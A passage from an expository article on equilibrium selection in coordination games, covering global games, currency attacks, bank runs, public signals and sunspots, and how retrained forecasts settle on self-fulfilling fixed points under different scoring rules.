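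The same reasoning explains the result for the n-player stag hunt in the previous section, where hunting pays 1 if everyone hunts and the safe option pays x. Van Damme and Carlsson assumed that each hunter sees x with a private error. A hunter whose signal is at the cutoff is equally likely to have any rank among the signals. With ten hunters, the chance that the other nine all have lower signals and hunt is therefore 1 in 10, so players hunt only if x is below 0.1. From this hunter's point of view, each of the other nine hunts with probability 1/2, so if their choices were independent, the chance that all nine hunt would be only 0.2%. The actual chance is much higher because their signals all depend on the same x. Harsanyi and Selten's rule gives a different answer because it treats the others' choices as independent.

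### A currency attack

Morris and Shin (1998), in *Unique Equilibrium in a Model of Self-Fulfilling Currency Attacks*, used a global game to explain when speculators force a government to give up a fixed exchange rate. They wrote that, by most accounts, Europe's Exchange Rate Mechanism had been vulnerable for at least two years before its crisis in the early 1990s, and the Mexican peso for perhaps a year before its own. A theory with several equilibria could explain why these attacks were possible but not why they happened when they did.

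In their model, a government pegs its currency above the market rate, and each speculator can attack the peg by selling the currency at a cost t. The strength of the economy is θ. If the government gives up the peg, the currency falls by R(θ) and each attacker makes R(θ) − t. Otherwise, each attacker loses t. In a stronger economy, the currency would fall less, and a larger share of speculators, a(θ), must attack to break the peg.

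The dominance regions arise naturally at the two extremes of the economy's strength, θ. If the economy is weak enough, the government gives up the peg even when nobody attacks. If it is strong enough, the fall in the currency would not cover the cost of attacking. Between these extremes, either outcome would be self-fulfilling if everyone knew θ. Morris and Shin gave each speculator a signal of θ with a small error and proved that the peg collapses when θ is at or below a single threshold θ* and survives when θ is above it.

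In this model, unlike in the investment game, the government moves last, the payoff jumps when enough speculators attack, and the reward also depends on θ. But attacking still pays more when others attack and less when the economy is stronger, so the elimination argument works. Heinemann and Illing (2000), in *Speculative Attacks*, extended the argument to a wider range of error distributions.

The Laplacian rule gives the threshold for small errors. If every share of attackers is equally likely, an attack succeeds with probability 1 − a(θ), so θ* solves

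(1 − a(θ*)) R(θ*) = t.

Morris and Shin's paper had R(θ*) = 2t instead. Heinemann (2000) corrected it in a comment with the same title, *Unique Equilibrium in a Model of Self-Fulfilling Currency Attacks*. The original formula is right only if, at the threshold, exactly half the speculators are needed to break the peg.

The correction matters for policy. Suppose R(θ) = 1 − θ, t = 0.09 and a(θ) = θ/2 for θ between 0 and 1, and the government abandons the peg even without an attack when θ is below 0. The corrected threshold is about 0.84. Capital controls that halve what each speculator can sell would double the share of speculators needed to break the peg, raising a(θ) to θ and lowering the threshold to 0.70. The original formula gives 0.82 in both cases. Morris and Shin had used it to conclude that such controls do little when speculators are well informed, which Heinemann showed was wrong.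 Raising the cost of attacking, t, also helps. With the controls in place, raising t from 0.09 to 0.16 lowers the threshold from 0.70 to 0.60.

Morris and Shin's survey applies the same rule to lenders who must decide whether to renew a loan. A lender who pulls out gets the collateral, and one who renews is repaid 1 if the borrower's project succeeds and 0 otherwise. In their example, the project succeeds if the share of lenders who pull out is less than θ/10. Lenders treat every share as equally likely, so they renew only if θ/10 is more than the value of the collateral. If θ comes from a standard normal distribution, the debt is worth 0.50 before θ is drawn if there is no collateral, but only about 0.22 if the collateral is worth 0.2. Collateral protects each lender in a default, but it also gives all of them more reason to pull out, which makes default much more likely.

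### A bank run

Bank runs fit the theory less easily. In *Demand–Deposit Contracts and the Probability of Bank Runs*, Goldstein and Pauzner (2005) started from Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig's 1983 model. The bank promises a fixed payment to anyone who withdraws early. If that payment is more than the bank could raise per depositor by selling its investments early, the bank fails when too many people withdraw. Some depositors turn out to need their money early. The others, called patient depositors, can wait for the long-term return but will want to run if they expect everyone else to. Here θ determines the probability that the long-term investment succeeds.

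When θ is very low, it falls in the lower dominance region, where patient depositors withdraw whatever the others do. The standard model has no upper dominance region, because a depositor who waits gets nothing if everyone else empties the bank, however good the investment. Goldstein and Pauzner therefore added the assumption that in the very best states, the investment pays its full return even if the bank sells it early. They suggest that a rich outside investor willing to buy the bank in those states would serve the same purpose. Without an upper region there are several equilibria, although they show that several other selection criteria favour the same one.

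The second difficulty is that a depositor's incentive to withdraw doesn't always increase with the number of others withdrawing. It is strongest when their withdrawals have just exhausted the bank's money. Beyond that point, waiting pays nothing, and extra withdrawals only reduce the chance that each person withdrawing is paid. Goldstein and Pauzner found a different proof that needs the incentive to rise only while waiting is still the better choice, but they had to assume that errors are uniformly distributed.

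Their formula for the threshold again treats every share of patient depositors running as equally likely. Consider a bank where each person deposits 1 and a fifth of depositors need their money early. The investment returns 5 per unit if it succeeds and nothing if it fails, or 1 if the bank sells it early. Suppose depositors value an amount c at 1 − e⁻ᶜ. If the bank pays 1.1 to anyone who withdraws early, patient depositors withdraw regardless of what others do when the probability of success is below about 67%. With small errors, the formula predicts a run whenever the probability is below about 79%. Between 67% and 79%, depositors run only because they expect others to. If the bank pays just 1, both thresholds are about 64%, so this kind of panic disappears.

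Goldstein and Pauzner use this to reconcile two accounts of bank runs. Runs follow bad news about the economy, yet many are panics at banks that would have survived had depositors stayed calm. In their model, θ determines what depositors expect each other to do. They found that a bank that promises more for early withdrawals is more exposed to runs. Its best contract offers less insurance to people who need money early than it would if runs were impossible, but still offers some, provided the investment is usually worth keeping.

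### One outcome, but which one?

By the theorem for two players and two actions, only one strategy survives for each player as the errors shrink, and the equilibrium they reach does not depend on how the errors are distributed.

Frankel, Morris and Pauzner (2003), in *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities*, proved the first claim for games with any number of players and actions, provided that higher actions by some players make higher actions more attractive to the others. The idea is easiest to see with two actions and identical players. Suppose elimination stopped with a gap between a lower cutoff and a higher one. A player whose signal was exactly at either cutoff would be indifferent if everyone used that cutoff. The players at the two cutoffs would have the same beliefs about how many others had higher signals, since a player's signal gives no information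 about its rank. But the player at the higher cutoff would expect a higher θ and so would strictly prefer to invest. They cannot both be indifferent, so there can be no gap. With more actions, the proof compares whole strategies by sliding one along the scale of signals until it touches the other.

This proof shows that there is only one outcome, but not which one. With two actions and identical players, the Laplacian rule gives that outcome for any distribution of errors. Morris and Shin work through a three-player case where two players are much better informed than the third. The players' beliefs at the cutoff are no longer uniform, but the Laplacian action is still selected.

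When two players have different payoffs, the outcome is still the same under any distribution of errors. Suppose one player's payoff from joint investment is θ + 0.25 and the other's is θ − 0.25, which gives the previous section's payoffs of 0.8 and 0.3 at θ = 0.55. The players use slightly different cutoffs. If the first player, at their own cutoff, thinks the second will invest with probability q, then the second, at theirs, thinks the first will invest with probability 1 − q, because both judge the gap between their signals by the same distribution. Each player is indifferent at their cutoff, so q and 1 − q are also the levels of confidence they need to invest. With small errors, both cutoffs are therefore close to the θ at which the two required levels add up to 1, which is Harsanyi and Selten's condition for a tie. Here that θ is 1/2, where the first player needs 25% confidence and the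 second needs 75%.

With more actions, the distribution of the errors can affect which equilibrium is selected. Players then have several cutoffs, which may be very close together, and a player at one cutoff must estimate how many others are between it and the next. That estimate depends on the shape of the distribution. Frankel and colleagues constructed a symmetric game with two players and four actions in which the equilibrium selected depends on the distribution, even as the errors vanish. Basteck, Daniëls and Heinemann (2013), in *Characterising Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities*, completed the list of games for which counting players and actions is enough to determine whether the distribution matters.

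| Game with strategic complementarities | Same selection for every error distribution? |
|---|---|
| Two players, at least one with only two actions | Always |
| Any number of identical players, two actions | Always |
| Two identical players, three actions | Always |
| Two identical players, four actions | Not always |
| Three identical players, three actions | Not always |
| Two different players, three actions each | Not always |
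| Three different players, two actions each | Not always |

Morris and Shin describe a practical counterpart to the last case, a model of currency attacks by Giancarlo Corsetti and colleagues with one large speculator and many small ones. In that model, whether the peg survives can depend on whether the large speculator is better informed than the small ones, no matter how well informed they all are.

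Basteck and colleagues also proved that, as the errors vanish, the equilibrium selected at a given θ depends only on the payoffs at that θ and the distribution of the errors. The distance and probability of the dominance regions don't affect it, and neither does the way payoffs change between θ and those regions. An economist could therefore choose a different source of uncertainty, such as interest rates rather than reserves, and get the same prediction. Adding an action can still change the prediction. In one of their examples, lenders who can only withdraw or renew an unsecured loan choose to withdraw. When they can also ask for collateral, they renew without it.

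### What the result requires

Strategic complementarity allows each elimination to lead to the next. If investing is more attractive when others invest, a limit on how often they invest also limits how attractive investing can be. Morris and Shin show that if complementarity fails at the threshold, some distribution of errors will prevent players from using that threshold in equilibrium. But selection doesn't always require complementarity. *Global Games with Strategic Substitutes* proves a similar selection result for a class of two-action games in which acting is less rewarding when others act, as long as the players' payoffs differ in ways they all know.

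The argument needs both dominance regions, because they start the process. If everyone knew that θ could never be negative, nothing would rule out investing at low signals, and investing at every signal would be an equilibrium. Payoffs must also rise with θ, since otherwise players could be indifferent at two different cutoffs.

The errors must concern something that affects everyone. Van Damme and Carlsson contrast their result with a stag hunt in which each hunter has a small, independent chance of meeting a hare worth more than a share of the stag. Suppose ten hunters must all cooperate to catch the stag, and each has a 1% chance of meeting such a hare. If hunters keep hunting the stag unless they meet one, the probability that the other nine all do so is 0.99⁹, or about 91%. This is an equilibrium if the safe alternative is worth at most 91% of a share of the stag, but everyone playing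 safe is also an equilibrium, so this kind of private uncertainty doesn't select between them. Van Damme and Carlsson thought the choice between the two kinds of uncertainty had to depend on the situation.

Players must also know how the errors are distributed, know that the others know it, and so on. Morris and Shin admit that this is hard to defend literally, since the theory was meant to avoid assuming such common knowledge about θ. The reasoning can also require many steps of elimination. If players with σ = 0.01 can manage only three, their behaviour is determined for signals below about 0.07 or above about 0.93, but not for those in between. Morris and Shin reply that players need not reason this way, because the Laplacian rule leads them to the same action. This makes the prediction more plausible, but it replaces a proof about rational players with an assumption about how people form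 beliefs, which experiments would have to test.

Finally, the players' shared information must be vague compared with their private signals. If they share some idea of which values of θ are likely, the result holds only when their private errors are small enough, and a precise public signal can bring back several equilibria. This makes it hard to use the theory to choose a public forecast. At θ = 0.6 and σ = 0.1, an analyst who knew θ could privately predict that 84% of people would invest. But if the analyst published that figure, readers who trusted it could work out that θ was 0.6. They would then be playing the original game, where everyone investing and nobody investing are both equilibria.

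## The view that payoffs alone do not select: public signals, sunspots and history

Private noise selects an equilibrium only when the players lack precise shared information. Many economists think people who need to coordinate usually have such information, because they see the same headlines and prices and remember what happened last time. This shared information can determine the outcome when the payoffs alone do not.

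### Focal points, bank runs and sunspots

Thomas Schelling gave the best-known examples in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He asked people where and when they would go to meet someone in New York if the two had made no plan and could not communicate. Most chose Grand Central Station, and almost everyone chose noon. Any meeting place is as good as any other if both people go there, so payoff dominance and risk dominance both produce ties. People break the tie with something other than payoffs, such as how famous a place is. Schelling called a choice a focal point if it stands out to each person and each expects it to stand out to the other. A precedent can have the same effect, since two people who met at the station last year will probably go there again. Harsanyi and Selten excluded such explanations by requiring a solution to depend only on the game's mathematical structure.

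Diamond and Dybvig (1983), in *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity*, showed how a sound bank can be in a similar position. Suppose each depositor puts in 1, and the bank invests it in a project that pays 2 after two years, or 1 if the bank ends it after one year. A quarter of the depositors will turn out to need their money after a year, and the bank promises 1.28 to anyone who withdraws then. If only that quarter withdraws, the rest get 1.81 each by waiting. If everyone tries to withdraw, the bank runs out of money after paying 78% of them, and anyone who waited gets nothing. Waiting is the better choice as long as fewer than about 56% of depositors withdraw, so the expectation of calm and the expectation of a run are both self-fulfilling.

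Diamond and Dybvig suggested that the choice between the two equilibria might depend on anything that all depositors observe, such as a bad earnings report, a run at another bank, a negative government forecast or sunspots. In a passage that appears in the lecture notes *Lecture 3*, Diamond later wrote that a run needs "something that all (or nearly all) depositors see (and believe that others see)".

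Economists use the word "sunspot" for any event that people observe but that has no effect on their preferences, their resources or what they can produce. Costas Azariadis, in *Self-fulfilling Prophecies* (1981), and David Cass and Karl Shell, in *Do Sunspots Matter?* (1983), showed that such events can affect an economy if people expect them to. Suppose that in the investment game with θ = 0.4, everyone invests in years with many sunspots and stays out in other years. In a sunspot year, each player expects the others to invest and gains 0.4 by joining them. In any other year, a player who invested alone would lose 0.6. Nobody gains by ignoring the sunspots, and a forecaster who predicts investment from sunspots will always be right. This works only when θ is between 0 and 1, but within that range it works however common sunspot years are, so the payoffs don't determine how often people invest.

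Sunspots also explain why anyone would use a bank that might suffer a run. Dybvig (2025) recalled in his Nobel lecture that people will deposit money if the probability of a run is small and depends on some noise that everyone observes. The highest probability they will accept depends on their attitude to risk. If the depositors in the example value an amount c at 1 − e⁻²ᶜ, they prefer putting all their savings in the bank to investing alone when the chance of a run is below about 3.5%.

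A bank or government can also remove the bad equilibrium by changing the payoffs. If the bank stops paying once half its depositors have withdrawn, those who wait are sure of at least 1.44, more than the 1.28 they would get by running. Diamond and Dybvig found that this works perfectly only if the bank knows how many people will need their money early. Otherwise, it may turn away some people who need their money. Government deposit insurance avoids this problem, and if the number is known, the insurance costs nothing because the promise alone prevents the run.

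This account of runs is hard to test, because if almost any public event can cause a run, hardly any observation would count against the theory. The same lecture notes attribute this objection to Gary Gorton, an economist who studies banking panics. In *Multiple equilibria?*, a review for Germany's central bank, Anand and König (2026) make the related objection that multiple equilibria limit a model's use for analysing policy. They recommend global games, which keep the idea of a self-fulfilling crisis but give a single, testable prediction. Critics reply that this prediction depends on assumptions about information that are no easier to test.

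### How much public information is too much

Suppose all players in the investment game see a public signal y, such as an official statistic, before they get their private signals. Its error has a standard deviation of τ, while σ is still that of the private errors. A player who sees the private signal x then estimates θ as

(σ²y + τ²x) / (σ² + τ²).

Morris and Shin look for equilibria in which everyone invests when this estimate is above some cutoff κ. An opponent's estimate is above κ if their private signal is above κ + (σ²/τ²)(κ − y). A player whose own estimate is exactly κ expects an opponent's signal to be κ on average, with a variance of σ²(σ² + 2τ²)/(σ² + τ²). This player therefore thinks that an opponent will stay out with probability Φ(√γ(κ − y)), where

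γ = (σ²/τ⁴)(σ² + τ²)/(σ² + 2τ²).

Investing is worth κ minus that probability. It must be worth exactly zero at the cutoff, so

κ = Φ(√γ(κ − y)).

We can test this fixed-point equation in the same way as the one for the bank-run map. As κ rises, the right-hand side rises fastest at κ = y, where its slope is √(γ/2π). If γ is at most 2π, the slope never exceeds 1, so there is only one solution. Morris and Shin show that in this case the elimination argument of the previous section still leaves a single strategy. If γ is above 2π, there are three solutions for some values of y.

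The next table shows what happens when σ is 0.1.

| Error in public signal, τ | γ | Values of y with several equilibria | Cutoffs when y = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.5 | None | 0.50 |
| 0.15 | 11.7 | 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.07, 0.50, 0.93 |
| 0.1 | 66.7 | 0.25 to 0.75 | 0.00, 0.50, 1.00 |
| 0.05 | 1,333 | 0.07 to 0.93 | 0.00, 0.50, 1.00 |

When τ is 0.15, the public signal is less accurate than each player's private signal, yet there can still be three equilibria. Suppose y is 0.5 and everyone uses the cutoff of 0.07. A player whose estimate is exactly 0.07 must have seen an unusually low private signal, and so expects almost everyone else to be above the cutoff and to invest. That makes investing just worthwhile even in a poor project. By the same reasoning, a player at the cutoff of 0.93 expects almost everyone else to stay out. But if y is 0.4, the public signal is bad enough to leave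 only one equilibrium. Several equilibria therefore require a public signal that is fairly precise but doesn't clearly favor either investing or staying out.

The condition becomes harder to meet as public information improves. Reducing τ from 0.1 to 0.01 lowers the largest σ that guarantees a single equilibrium from about 0.034 to about 0.00035, so a public signal ten times as precise requires private signals about a hundred times as precise.

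### Why public news has such a large effect

Public news can have a surprisingly large effect even when there is only one equilibrium. In the first row of the table, suppose y falls from 0.6 to 0.4. A private signal 0.05 higher would keep a player's estimate of θ the same. But the lowest private signal at which players invest rises from about 0.19 to 0.81, so the news has about 13 times the effect that its information about θ would justify. Morris and Shin call this ratio the publicity multiplier, and for small changes around y = 0.5 it is about 15.

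Public news has an extra effect because it changes what players expect of each other. Bad public news slightly lowers each player's estimate of θ. Each player also knows that the others have seen the news and will be less willing to invest, which is a further reason to stay out, and the others can work this out too. Bad news of the same quality that reached one player privately would only lower that player's estimate of θ.

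This can happen even when the public signal is almost useless for estimating θ. Suppose σ and τ both approach zero with σ² = cτ⁴. Private signals are then so much more precise that players ignore y in their estimates, but each still expects the others to have seen slightly worse signals when y is bad. In the limit, the cutoff solves

κ − √(2/c) Φ⁻¹(κ) = y.

With c = 1 and y = 1/3, the cutoff is about 0.565, compared with 0.5 without a public signal. (The survey prints 0.7, which doesn't follow from its own formula.) The effect grows with c. With c = 10, close to the point where several equilibria appear, the same news raises the cutoff to 0.90.

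Morris and Shin suggest that this is why financial markets seem to overreact when a central bank merely repeats what everyone knows. They also cite an indirect test by Michael Chwe, who studied the price of advertising during the Super Bowl, the final of the American football season. Advertisers pay more per viewer for large audiences than for small ones. Chwe guessed in advance which products people would want more if others had them, such as Macintosh computers and beer, and which they would not, such as batteries. He found that makers of the first kind paid the premium, as one would expect if advertisers value viewers' knowledge that others are watching. The result depends, however, on how Chwe classified the products.

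### Prices that bring back several equilibria

In these calculations, the quality of the public signal doesn't depend on the quality of private information. Angeletos and Werning (2006), in *Crises and Prices*, argue that this is unrealistic, because much public information comes from what people do with their private information. Before Argentina's crisis of 2001–2002, for example, the forward price of the peso and the level of bank deposits fell throughout 2001. The news media reported these declines widely, and important decision-makers followed them closely.

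In their model, people decide whether to attack a currency peg or some other status quo, which collapses if the share who attack is greater than its strength θ. There is always a single equilibrium if σ is at most √(2π)τ². Before deciding, people trade an asset that will pay θ. Those with precise private information trade on it more aggressively, so the price follows θ more closely. Random changes in the asset's supply stop the price from revealing θ exactly. If these changes have a standard deviation of s and traders' aversion to risk is r, the price is a public signal of θ with an error of

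τ = rsσ².

Take r = s = 1. If σ is 1, the price also has an error of 1, and there is one equilibrium because 1 is below √(2π), or about 2.5. If σ falls to 0.5, the error in the price falls to 0.25. A single equilibrium now requires σ to be at most about 0.16, and 0.5 is above that, so there are several. If the public signal's error had stayed at 1, there would still be a single equilibrium after private information improved.

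This reverses the main result on global games. When private errors shrink and the price becomes more informative as a result, the game gets closer to the original one, which has two equilibria. Angeletos and Werning found the same when people see a noisy public measure of how many others are attacking, as depositors do when the news covers a run. If the asset's return depends on the attack, the price can also take several values. A high price discourages people from attacking, and the smaller attack justifies the high price.

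The reversal depends on how fast the price becomes a more precise signal as private information improves. Angeletos and Werning also consider an asset whose return is only partly related to θ. If the unrelated part doesn't shrink, the price never becomes a very precise signal of θ, and sufficiently good private information again leaves one equilibrium, but better private information can create several equilibria over some range before it removes them. An economist who wants to rule out several equilibria must therefore know how much the market price reveals.

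In *Observing Actions in Bayesian Games*, Kuhle and Grafenhofer (2019) gave players private signals about each other's actions as well as about the payoffs. If the signals about actions are precise, players can again coordinate on any of several equilibria, even though the signals are private.

Whether a single outcome is selected also depends on which payoffs the players are unsure about. In the previous section's games with many actions, they were unsure only about one number, θ. Veiel (2025), in *Essays on Information Economics*, considers two-player games in which every entry in the payoff table is uncertain. With more than two actions, shrinking the errors may then leave more than one outcome, even if a higher action by one player encourages a higher action by the other. Veiel finds that when the errors are symmetric, a single outcome is guaranteed only if players who change their actions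 one at a time, always to their own benefit, can never return to where they started.

### Any outcome can be the selected one

Weinstein and Yildiz (2007), in *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements*, made a more general criticism. An action is rationalizable if it survives the repeated elimination used in global games. When everyone knows that θ is 0.4, both investing and staying out are rationalizable. Private noise makes staying out the only rationalizable action, but other small changes to the players' beliefs would make investing the only one.

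They illustrate this with a version of Ariel Rubinstein's 1989 e-mail game. At first, θ is equally likely to be 0.4 or −0.4, and only player 1 learns which. If it is 0.4, player 1's computer sends a message to player 2's, and the computers automatically confirm each message they receive until one is lost. Each message has a 1/2 chance of being lost. Each player then sees how many messages their own computer sent and received, and decides whether to invest.

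If player 2 has received no message, player 2 thinks there is a 2/3 chance that θ is −0.4, in which case player 1 will stay out. Player 2 therefore stays out as well. If player 1 knows that θ is 0.4 but has received no confirmation, there is a 2/3 chance that the first message got lost and player 2 will stay out. Investing is then worth at most 0.4 − 2/3, which is negative, so player 1 stays out too. The same argument applies after every later message. Even after 20 messages, when both players know that θ is 0.4, know that the other knows it, and so on for many levels, they stay out.

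The outcome reverses if −0.4 becomes 1.2, a value at which investing is dominant. A player 2 who has received nothing thinks there is a 2/3 chance that θ is 1.2 and player 1 will therefore invest, so player 2 invests too. A player 1 who knows that θ is 0.4 but has received no confirmation then expects player 2 to invest with probability at least 2/3. Investing is therefore worth at least 0.4 − 1/3, which is positive. The same reasoning applies after every later message, so the players always invest. After many messages, their beliefs match across the two versions for many levels, but they invest in this version and not in the other.

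Weinstein and Yildiz studied games with finitely many players and actions, in which each action would be dominant under some payoffs that the players cannot rule out. They proved that if an action is rationalizable in a finite model of the players' beliefs, then there are beliefs arbitrarily close to the original ones under which it is the only rationalizable action, and it remains so under further small changes to the beliefs. Beliefs are close if they almost agree for many levels, starting with what each player believes about θ, then what each believes about the others' beliefs. An earlier draft, Yildiz (2004), *Generic Uniqueness of Rationalizable Actions*, describes a game with several outcomes as lying on the border between situations that each have only one.

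An economist who can observe only some levels of people's beliefs therefore cannot safely rule out any rationalizable action, whether by risk dominance or by payoff dominance. Weinstein and Yildiz show this with Morris and Shin's public signal, choosing σ² = 2πτ⁴ so that there is always a single equilibrium. If θ is 0.4 and both errors are very small, players who see private signals close to 0.4 invest when y is 0.6 and stay out when y is 0.5. Private noise alone therefore selects the risk-dominant equilibrium only because no public signal favours the other one.

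How much this matters depends on what counts as a small change. When τ is very small, a public signal of 0.6 is extremely unlikely if θ is 0.4. In both versions of the e-mail game, θ initially has only a 1/2 chance of being 0.4. In 1997, Atsushi Kajii and Stephen Morris used a stricter test, which requires a nearby model to give the original payoffs a high probability from the start. Weinstein and Yildiz acknowledge that under this test, a nearby model can select staying out at θ = 0.4 but none can select investing. They reply that the stricter test suits situations where everyone knows how the signals arose. In many real situations there was no such initial stage, and people have beliefs that an economist can only partly observe.

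### Replies

In reply, Morris, Shin and Yildiz (2016) argue in *Common belief foundations of global games* that private noise produces a unique outcome when it makes players' rank beliefs approximately common certainty. A player's rank belief is the probability the player assigns to having a higher payoff parameter than the others. Rank beliefs are approximately common certainty when everyone is nearly sure of them, nearly sure that everyone else is, and so on. The paper proves that only one action is rationalizable under this condition.

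A public signal makes a player's rank beliefs depend on their private signal. Suppose τ is 0.1 and a player's private signal is 0.2 above y. If σ is also 0.1, the player thinks there is a 79% chance that another player's signal is lower. A player whose signal is 0.2 below y thinks there is only a 21% chance of this. If σ is 0.01, the two figures are 56% and 44%. As σ shrinks further, the chance approaches 50% for every player, whatever signals they have seen.

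Slides for an earlier version, Morris and Shin (2007), *Common Belief Foundations of Global Games*, give two examples of people judging how they compare with others. A student who knows only their own exam score must judge whether they did well or the exam was easy. A speculator whose losses grow after a central bank raises interest rates must judge whether others are losing as much. There is also a single outcome if people with better signals are no more likely to think they rank above others. Several outcomes become possible if better signals make people more confident that they rank above others, as happens with a public signal and normally distributed errors.

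Rank beliefs also help explain the e-mail game. A player who knows that θ is 0.4 always thinks there is a 2/3 chance that the other player has seen one fewer message. In the first version, having seen fewer messages makes the other player more likely to stay out, so investing would be worthwhile only if θ were above 2/3. In the second version, it makes the other player more likely to invest, so θ need only be above 1/3. The risk-dominance threshold of 1/2 applies only if each player thinks the other is equally likely to be more or less optimistic.

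This answers an objection the slides attribute to the economist Christopher Sims: arguing about the precision of signals is pointless if nobody can say what the signals are. An economist can ask people how they think they compare with others without identifying any signal. But the theorem doesn't show that people hold the beliefs it requires, and well-publicised news gives them a reason not to hold those beliefs.

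Penta (2013), in *On the structure of rationalizability for arbitrary spaces of uncertainty*, questioned the assumption that any action might be dominant. In an auction, those actions would include bids that no sensible bidder would make. Players would have to doubt that the others were rational, knew the rules, or preferred to pay less. An economist may be willing to assume that players have no such doubts.

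Penta showed that much of the result survives without this assumption. It holds for any action that a chain of unique best replies connects to an action that might be dominant. In one example, two people each propose a quantity of a public good from 0 to 1 in steps of a quarter, and they get the average of their proposals. Only 0 and 1 can be dominant, but 1/2 is the best reply for someone who wants 1/4 and expects the other to propose 0. Such a chain connects every proposal to 0 or 1, so small changes in beliefs can select any rationalizable proposal.

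If a bank has no rich investor to rescue it, withdrawing is always a depositor's best reply when everyone else withdraws, so it is always rationalizable. No change in depositors' beliefs can therefore make leaving money in the bank the only rationalizable action. Small doubts can still make a run the only outcome, because withdrawing is dominant when the bank's investments are bad enough.

In *Robust Predictions in Dynamic Games with Incomplete Information*, Wang (2026) extends a result by Penta and Peio Zuazo-Garin on games in which players know the payoffs and are unsure only whether one of them can see the other's action before choosing. A prediction that survives this doubt is that each player takes either the action they would choose if they moved first and the other could see it, or the best reply to the action the other would choose in that position. In the investment game, a player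 who moved first and could be seen would invest whenever θ was above 0, because the other would follow. Both players should therefore invest at θ = 0.4, whereas small private errors about the payoffs would lead them to stay out.

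## Selection by retraining: a forecaster that follows its data

Risk dominance, private signals and public news influence which equilibrium occurs through the people who respond to a forecast. The forecaster can also influence this by correcting its errors. Organisations that publish forecasts usually refit them to recent outcomes. If the forecasts affect those outcomes, each correction changes the data used for the next one, and the final forecast can depend on the initial one.

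### Stable forecasts

In 2020, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, with Juan Perdomo and Tijana Zrnic, called a model performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data that results from using it. The comparison holds that data fixed, although using a different model would have produced different data.

In a post that later became part of Oesterheld and colleagues' paper, Treutlein and Hudson prove that for a single probability under a strictly proper scoring rule, the stable forecasts are exactly the fixed points. All three fixed points of the bank-run map are therefore performatively stable. Despite the name, this doesn't mean that a forecast slightly away from one of these points will return to it.

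### Repeated retraining

Suppose the newspaper publishes the same forecast for many similar banks, counts the runs, and publishes the observed frequency as its next forecast. Each round replaces p with f(p). The table shows how the forecasts of four newspapers change from different starting values.

| First forecast | After 1 round | After 5 | After 10 | After 20 | After 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
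| 0.50 | 0.476 | 0.317 | 0.116 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 0.59 | 0.588 | 0.572 | 0.519 | 0.135 | 0.100 |
| 0.61 | 0.612 | 0.627 | 0.670 | 0.858 | 0.899 |
| 0.70 | 0.718 | 0.803 | 0.880 | 0.900 | 0.900 |

Close to a fixed point, each round multiplies the remaining distance by the slope of the map. The slope is 0.4 at 0.1 and 0.64 at 0.9, so forecasts near these points move towards them. At 0.6 the slope is 1.225, so forecasts near 0.6 move away. Forecasts that start below 0.6 end at 0.1, and those that start above it end at 0.9. A newspaper that bases its first forecast on a historical rate of 5% will eventually announce 10%, while one that begins during a panic may eventually announce 90%.

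Hardt, Mendler-Dünner and their co-authors proved that retraining converges to a unique stable model if their measure of the model's influence on the data, often written ρ, is below 1. For the newspaper under the quadratic rule, ρ is the steepest slope of the map, which is about 1.25, so the guarantee doesn't apply, as it never does where several forecasts would be accurate.

Retraining also does not select fixed points by their score. Suppose an event happens with probability 0.9 if the forecast is above 0.3, and never happens otherwise. A forecaster who starts at 0.5 moves to 0.9 and stays there, with an average quadratic score of −0.09. A forecast of 0 would have been perfectly accurate and scored 0.

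Retraining can fail to settle even when there is only one accurate forecast. Suppose drivers avoid a road when a jam seems likely. The chance of a jam is 95% for forecasts up to 20%, then falls by 1.5 percentage points for each extra point in the forecast until it reaches 5% at a forecast of 80%, where it stays for higher forecasts. The only accurate forecast is 50%. A traffic service that starts at 60% and retrains after each forecast will announce 35%, 72.5% and 16.25%, and then alternate between 95% and 5% forever.

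Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, found that including older data in retraining can help the forecasts converge. If each round uses the average of the last two datasets, they can guarantee convergence up to an influence of about 1.155 on their own measure, compared with 1 when each round uses only the latest data. The stable points stay the same. In the road example, this averaging brings the forecast to 50% after some swings. In the bank example, the forecast still moves away from the fixed point at 0.6, but the distance grows by about 15% a round instead of 22.5%.

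### Small steps and the scoring rule

A forecaster can also adjust its forecast a little at a time, in whichever direction would have improved its score. Write G(p) for the expected score of an honest forecaster when the true probability is p, and g(p) for the slope of G. Any strictly proper score can then be written as

S(p, q) = G(p) + g(p)(q − p),

wherever G has a slope. If p changes while the true probability q stays fixed, the score changes at the rate g′(p)(q − p), because the two terms in g(p) cancel. Setting q = f(p) gives the direction of learning:

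g′(p)(f(p) − p).

Programmers call this a stop-gradient, because the calculation treats f(p) as a constant even though it depends on p. A forecaster that also accounted for that dependence would be looking for the performatively optimal forecast, which scores best once its influence on the outcome is included but is not necessarily accurate.

Under the quadratic rule, g′(p) is 2, and under the logarithmic rule it is 1/(p(1 − p)). The logarithmic rule therefore moves the forecast twice as fast at p = 0.5 and more than five times as fast at p = 0.1. But both rules, like every rule with positive g′, move the forecast up when f(p) is above p and down when f(p) is below p. If the steps are small, the choice among these rules changes how quickly the newspaper reaches 0.1 or 0.9, but not which one it reaches.

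Treutlein and Hudson proved that small steps starting near a fixed point converge to it if the slope of f there is below 1. Full retraining converges only if the slope is between −1 and 1. Small steps therefore work on the road, where the slope is −1.5. If the service moves its forecast only a fifth of the way towards the latest frequency each time, its forecasts go from 60% to 55% to 52.5% and on towards 50%.

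The conditions on the step and on g′ both matter. Suppose the newspaper's initial forecast is 0.001 and each step is 0.01 times the direction of learning. Under the quadratic rule, the first step moves the forecast to about 0.003, and the forecast eventually reaches 0.1. Under the logarithmic rule, g′ is about 1,000 at the starting point, so the first step moves the forecast to 0.80, past the boundary at 0.6, and the forecast ends at 0.9. Software that adjusts the log-odds of a forecast avoids such jumps, because the direction of learning under the logarithmic rule is then just f(p) − p.

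A strictly proper rule can also have g′ equal to zero at isolated points. If G(p) = (p − 0.3)⁴, for example, g′ is zero at 0.3. A newspaper that starts at 0.5 and takes small steps will slow down as it approaches 0.3 and never get past it, although the chance of a run at that forecast is only 24.6%.

The result also applies only to forecasts of a single probability. With three or more possible outcomes, the scoring rule affects both how fast and in which direction the forecast moves, so two rules can lead from the same starting forecast to different fixed points.

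### Learning from one outcome at a time

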